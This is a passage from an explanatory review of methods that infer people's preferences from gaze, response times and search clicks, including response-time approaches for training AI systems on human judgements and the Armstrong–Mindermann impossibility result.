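However, this only works if both look-ups take the same effort. If thinking about the second night takes extra effort, as in Felso's model of planning, the same click also fits someone who cares fully about the second night but would give up more than 2.5 points to avoid the extra effort. Clicks alone can't distinguish these two people, but a choice with no hidden rewards can. With all four rewards visible from the start, Ben would almost certainly take route B if he cared about later outcomes, but would take it only 18% of the time if he didn't.

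### Inferring preferences from gaze

Researchers have tested the basic idea on a simpler problem, choosing a snack. Snacks suit this test because people can rate them beforehand, which gives a measure of what they want that doesn't depend on what they choose.

Russek, Callaway and Griffiths (2023), in *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations*, used a neural network to infer how much a person values different foods from their fixations, the moments when their gaze rests on one thing. They simulated fixations with a cognitive model that takes the value of each food as input, then trained the network to infer the values from the fixations. The network could recover the values behind the simulated fixations, and training it on simulated data first could also help it predict real people's reported preferences from their fixations. The improvement over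 inferring preferences from choices alone was slight, but the network could also make predictions before the person had chosen, which a method based on choices can't do. A journal version, *Inverting Cognitive Models With Neural Networks to Infer Preferences From Fixations*, followed in 2024.

The simulated data are useful because neural networks need a lot of data and eye-tracking data are scarce. Ho and Griffiths describe the same trade-off in predicting choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 training problems, models written by psychologists and economists tended to predict better than off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 problems, an unconstrained neural network predicted better than every existing psychological theory. Training on simulated data builds a psychological model's assumptions into the network, which helps when there is too little real data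 to do without them, but it also builds in the model's mistakes.

One of those assumptions concerns the costs of looking. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* fits a model of this kind to two experiments in which people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices among the ones they liked. The model has separate parameters for the cost of continuing to look and the cost of switching to a different item, so where a simulated person looks depends on these costs as well as on the snacks' values. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone's pooled data, which is reasonable for explaining average behaviour. But if Ben dislikes switching more than most people do, using the group's costs to interpret his reluctance to look around could lead to wrong conclusions about which snacks he likes.

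A second difficulty is that gaze may influence a choice instead of just reflecting what the person wants. Gaze does predict choices. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, the last thing a person looked at was enough to correctly predict 67.3% of choices between gambles. *The formation of preference in risky choice* reports that the probability of choosing a gamble was 0.29 higher, on average, when a person had looked at it more often than the alternative, even after the researchers allowed for how much each gamble was worth to the person.

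*An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites evidence that looking directly causes part of this bias. If so, anything that draws Ben's eye to a snack, such as bright packaging, makes him more likely to choose it, and a learner that treats long looks as a sign of liking will overestimate the snack's value from both his gaze and his choice. Researchers dispute the size and form of this effect. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) tested two predictions of a well-known family of models, which assume that attention multiplies an item's value, on several sets of food choices and found no evidence for either. People may also look at the snack they are about to pick because they have already decided. In that case, the last few looks carry the same information as the choice and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

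### Inferring preferences from response times

Most recent work that adds process data to preference learning uses response times, which are much cheaper to record than gaze. This work usually aims to train language models and other AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. A judgement shows which output a person prefers but not how strongly. Response times give some indication of strength, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

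The usual formal account is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other until the total reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in value between the options, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that, with the threshold set to 1, the model implies

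$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here r is the difference in value, Y is +1 if the person chooses the first option and −1 if they choose the second, and T is the time they take to decide. The formula is most useful when preferences are strong. The person chooses the better option 98.2% of the time if r is 2 and 99.8% of the time if r is 3, so it would take hundreds of choices to tell these values apart. But the average decision time differs a lot, at 0.48 units if r is 2 and 0.33 if r is 3. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a learner without response times grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their learner, which uses response times, grows much more slowly. Their experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, and they assume that everyone shares the same reward function.

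Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that last assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer option X, with a value difference of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer option Y, with a difference of 2. Averaged over everyone, Y is worth 0.25 more than X. But with a threshold of 1, people choose X about 52% of the time, so a learner given only anonymous choices would favour X. The people who prefer Y decide about twice as fast, and a learner also given response times can use this difference to work out the true average. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method's estimate converges to the true average as the data grow, even if each person makes only one choice.

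The researchers tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They had no independent measure of what these people wanted, so they compared the inferred preferences with an average of estimates they had made from each person's choices. The cosine similarity to this target was 0.998 with response times and about 0.993 without them. Both figures are close to the maximum of 1, so the practical gain in this case was small.

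*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a similar theoretical case for response times. It proves that a model inferring a new person's preferences from a few examples can't do so for every possible person if it sees only which option they chose. Adding response times removes this limitation, provided that people follow the drift-diffusion model.

The evidence from real text judgements is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the assumptions of the drift-diffusion model and assumes only that when the same person answers faster, their preference is probably stronger. With simulated response times, the method matched a standard learner using 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, a set of text judgements by 227 crowdworkers, response times didn't help. Using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength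 instead raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, so the method itself can work on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because they included the time workers spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

Planning creates the same problem. Ana may take a long time to book a trip because two routes are almost equally good, or because she looks up six places before deciding, even if she then has a very clear favourite. A learner that assumes drift-diffusion would infer from her slow choice that she hardly cares which route she takes. It would also infer that Ben, who compared two immediate rewards and left, has strong preferences. Clicks would help because they show how much of her time Ana spent searching.

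### Using measured strategies as a prior

The simplest use of the Mouselab-MDP results doesn't require any clicks from the person whose preferences the learner wants to know. Researchers measure how often people in general use each strategy, and the learner averages over those strategies when it interprets a choice:

$$P(a \mid R) = \sum_S P(a \mid R, S)\,P(S)$$

In the two-route example, this already avoids most of the error. If the learner accounts for the 30% of people who don't look ahead, it estimates a 23% probability that Ben cares about later outcomes, compared with 0.02% if it assumes full planning.

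The learner has to assume that the measured frequencies apply to the new task, and its conclusions depend on which frequencies it uses. In the web of cash where the amounts vary most at the far ends, people used strategies of the "myopic planning" type on 6.5% of trials. In the version where the amounts have the same range everywhere, they inspected first steps until one was good enough on 17.9% of trials. If the learner takes these figures as the share of people who look only one step ahead, it gives a probability of 6% or 15%, respectively, that Ben cares. Neither is as overconfident as 0.02%, but the learner cannot determine which version is more like Ben's problem.

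The less obvious assumption is that P(S) doesn't depend on R. Everyone in these experiments played for the same game money, so the experiments show which strategies people use when they have that goal. They can't show whether people who care less about later outcomes look ahead less often, which the numbers 0.95 and 0.3 were meant to represent. To measure that, researchers would have to vary what people want, for example by paying some participants only for their first step.

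### Calibrating a person on a task with known rewards

A learner could instead infer Ben's own strategy from his clicks as he plans routes whose rewards the experimenter knows. It would then assume that he uses the same strategy on a problem where only he knows what the outcomes are worth to him.

This requires Ben's strategy to stay the same across tasks, and most of the evidence is against that. When the large rewards moved to the first steps, people almost never started with the far ends of the web, so a label like "goal-setting" doesn't describe what someone will do in both versions. Even people trained to start with the far ends often failed to apply the lesson to the road trip. The calibration task also gives people practice, which can change their strategy. Someone who discovers goal-setting on the last calibration trial will start the real task with a strategy that most of the calibration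 data don't show.

In principle, it would make more sense to carry over Felso's cost weights than a strategy label, but Felso didn't test whether a person's weights stay the same from one web to another.

Calibration looks more promising within a single kind of task. In the PowerWash Simulator study, players' locations in two levels of the game predicted their style in a third. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, knowing the rewards on some grids helped the learner slightly on average, but the simulated people planned the same way throughout. An experimenter could come close to these conditions by scattering problems with known rewards among the others, using similar maps and the same cost of looking, so that Ben has no reason to change strategy between them.

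It may also be possible to change the person instead of the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can be led to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model a learner assumes. For planning, this could mean prompting Ben to look at both steps before he chooses, which would make a learner's assumption of full planning more accurate. But prompting him to consider later outcomes may also suggest that he ought to care about them.

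### Inferring strategy and wants together

The most ambitious option is to infer both unknowns from the same records, using the equation at the start of this section. This needs no separate calibration task, but it requires an accurate model of how a person's wants affect their search, including how much they mind the effort.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, do the equivalent for one-off choices, without process data. They infer a person's preferences together with the limits on their thinking. In their example, 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. Nobody should want a third option of London without the coffee, but adding it might raise the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. The Boltzmann-rational model can't reproduce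 that increase, because in that model a new option can only take choices away from the others.

De Peuter and colleagues use a model in which people choose as well as they can with two kinds of noisy information: a rough impression of how good each option is, and comparisons between options on single attributes, such as whether a trip includes coffee. A trip to London with coffee clearly beats the same trip without it, and people take this as a sign that the trip with coffee is a good one. The learner jointly estimates the noise in the impressions, the error rate of the comparisons and the person's preferences.

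The model predicted choices better than the Boltzmann-rational model on all four sets of human data, which covered hotels, voting districts, cars and rented properties. A model that simply learns from data how the set of options shifts people's priorities did better on the districts and the cars. A combination of the two was best on the districts and the properties and tied for best on the hotels, but the purely data-driven model was still best on the cars. A theory of people's limits therefore helps a learner, but doesn't capture everything that affects people's choices. The neural-network simulations by Shah and colleagues also showed that better predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

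This learner never sees which comparisons a person made, so it has to average over all the ones they could have made. Clicks or gaze would show some of the comparisons they did make. Felso's method already does part of this for multi-step planning, inferring costs from clicks when the rewards are known. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences and planning biases together, but only from the path a person took, with no record of their search. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a related study by Hula and colleagues, in which players in simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponent plans and how impulsive they are. Combining these approaches would mean fitting a click model in which the costs, the strategy and the rewards are all unknown, and Ana's choice between the hills and the harbour shows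 how easily these can be mistaken for one another.

### Does the impossibility result still apply?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this trade-off has no limit if the learner assumes nothing about how people plan. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) is compatible with what a person does if p(R) produces exactly that behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. Ana's booking of the coast and the harbour, for example, is compatible with all of these:

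| Planner | What Ana wants |
|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what she does |
| Takes whichever action is least rewarding at that moment | To avoid exactly what she does |
| Plans as she really does, but with the sign of every reward reversed | The opposite of what she really wants |

More data can't rule out any of these, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what Ana would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for any compatible pair also produces the person's behaviour, and only a few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the first three explanations, so these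 are always among the simplest. The fourth is about as simple as the truth, since it only adds two minus signs. The true explanation is probably much longer than the first three, because it must specify all of a person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for this last step but don't prove it.

The proof still holds when clicks are added, because a click is also an action and a belief state is also a situation in which a person acts. If the learner treats the whole session as one long series of actions, versions of the same four explanations still fit. For example, Ana might click on far ends, stop at a +48 and take the route to it because she wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. No sequence of clicks could rule this out. Even with a complete record of her thoughts, the learner would still have to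 decide which of them count as wanting something and which as working out how to get it.

With click data, weaker assumptions can be enough to infer what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. One is that people would rather gain money than lose it, which rules out the reversed explanation in every experiment in the web of cash. Another is that a reward Ben never uncovered can't have affected his choice. Given this assumption, the click record shows that his choice of route A is no evidence of how he values the later rewards. Without the record, the learner would need a much stronger assumption about how far ahead he looked.

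A third possible assumption is that wants change more slowly than strategies. Under this assumption, if someone clicks on first steps for ten trials and then switches to far ends, the switch would reflect learning rather than a sudden interest in the future. This seems reasonable over half an hour in a laboratory, but much less so over several years.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must already share assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and often agree. But they also cite evidence that these judgements differ between cultures and that one person's can change with the order of the questions. The disagreement hardly matters for the simplest assumptions, such as that people prefer gains to losses. It matters more for deciding whether Ben skipped the later rewards because he doesn't care about them or because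 looking was a chore. People who know him well might disagree, and his clicks would be the same in both cases.
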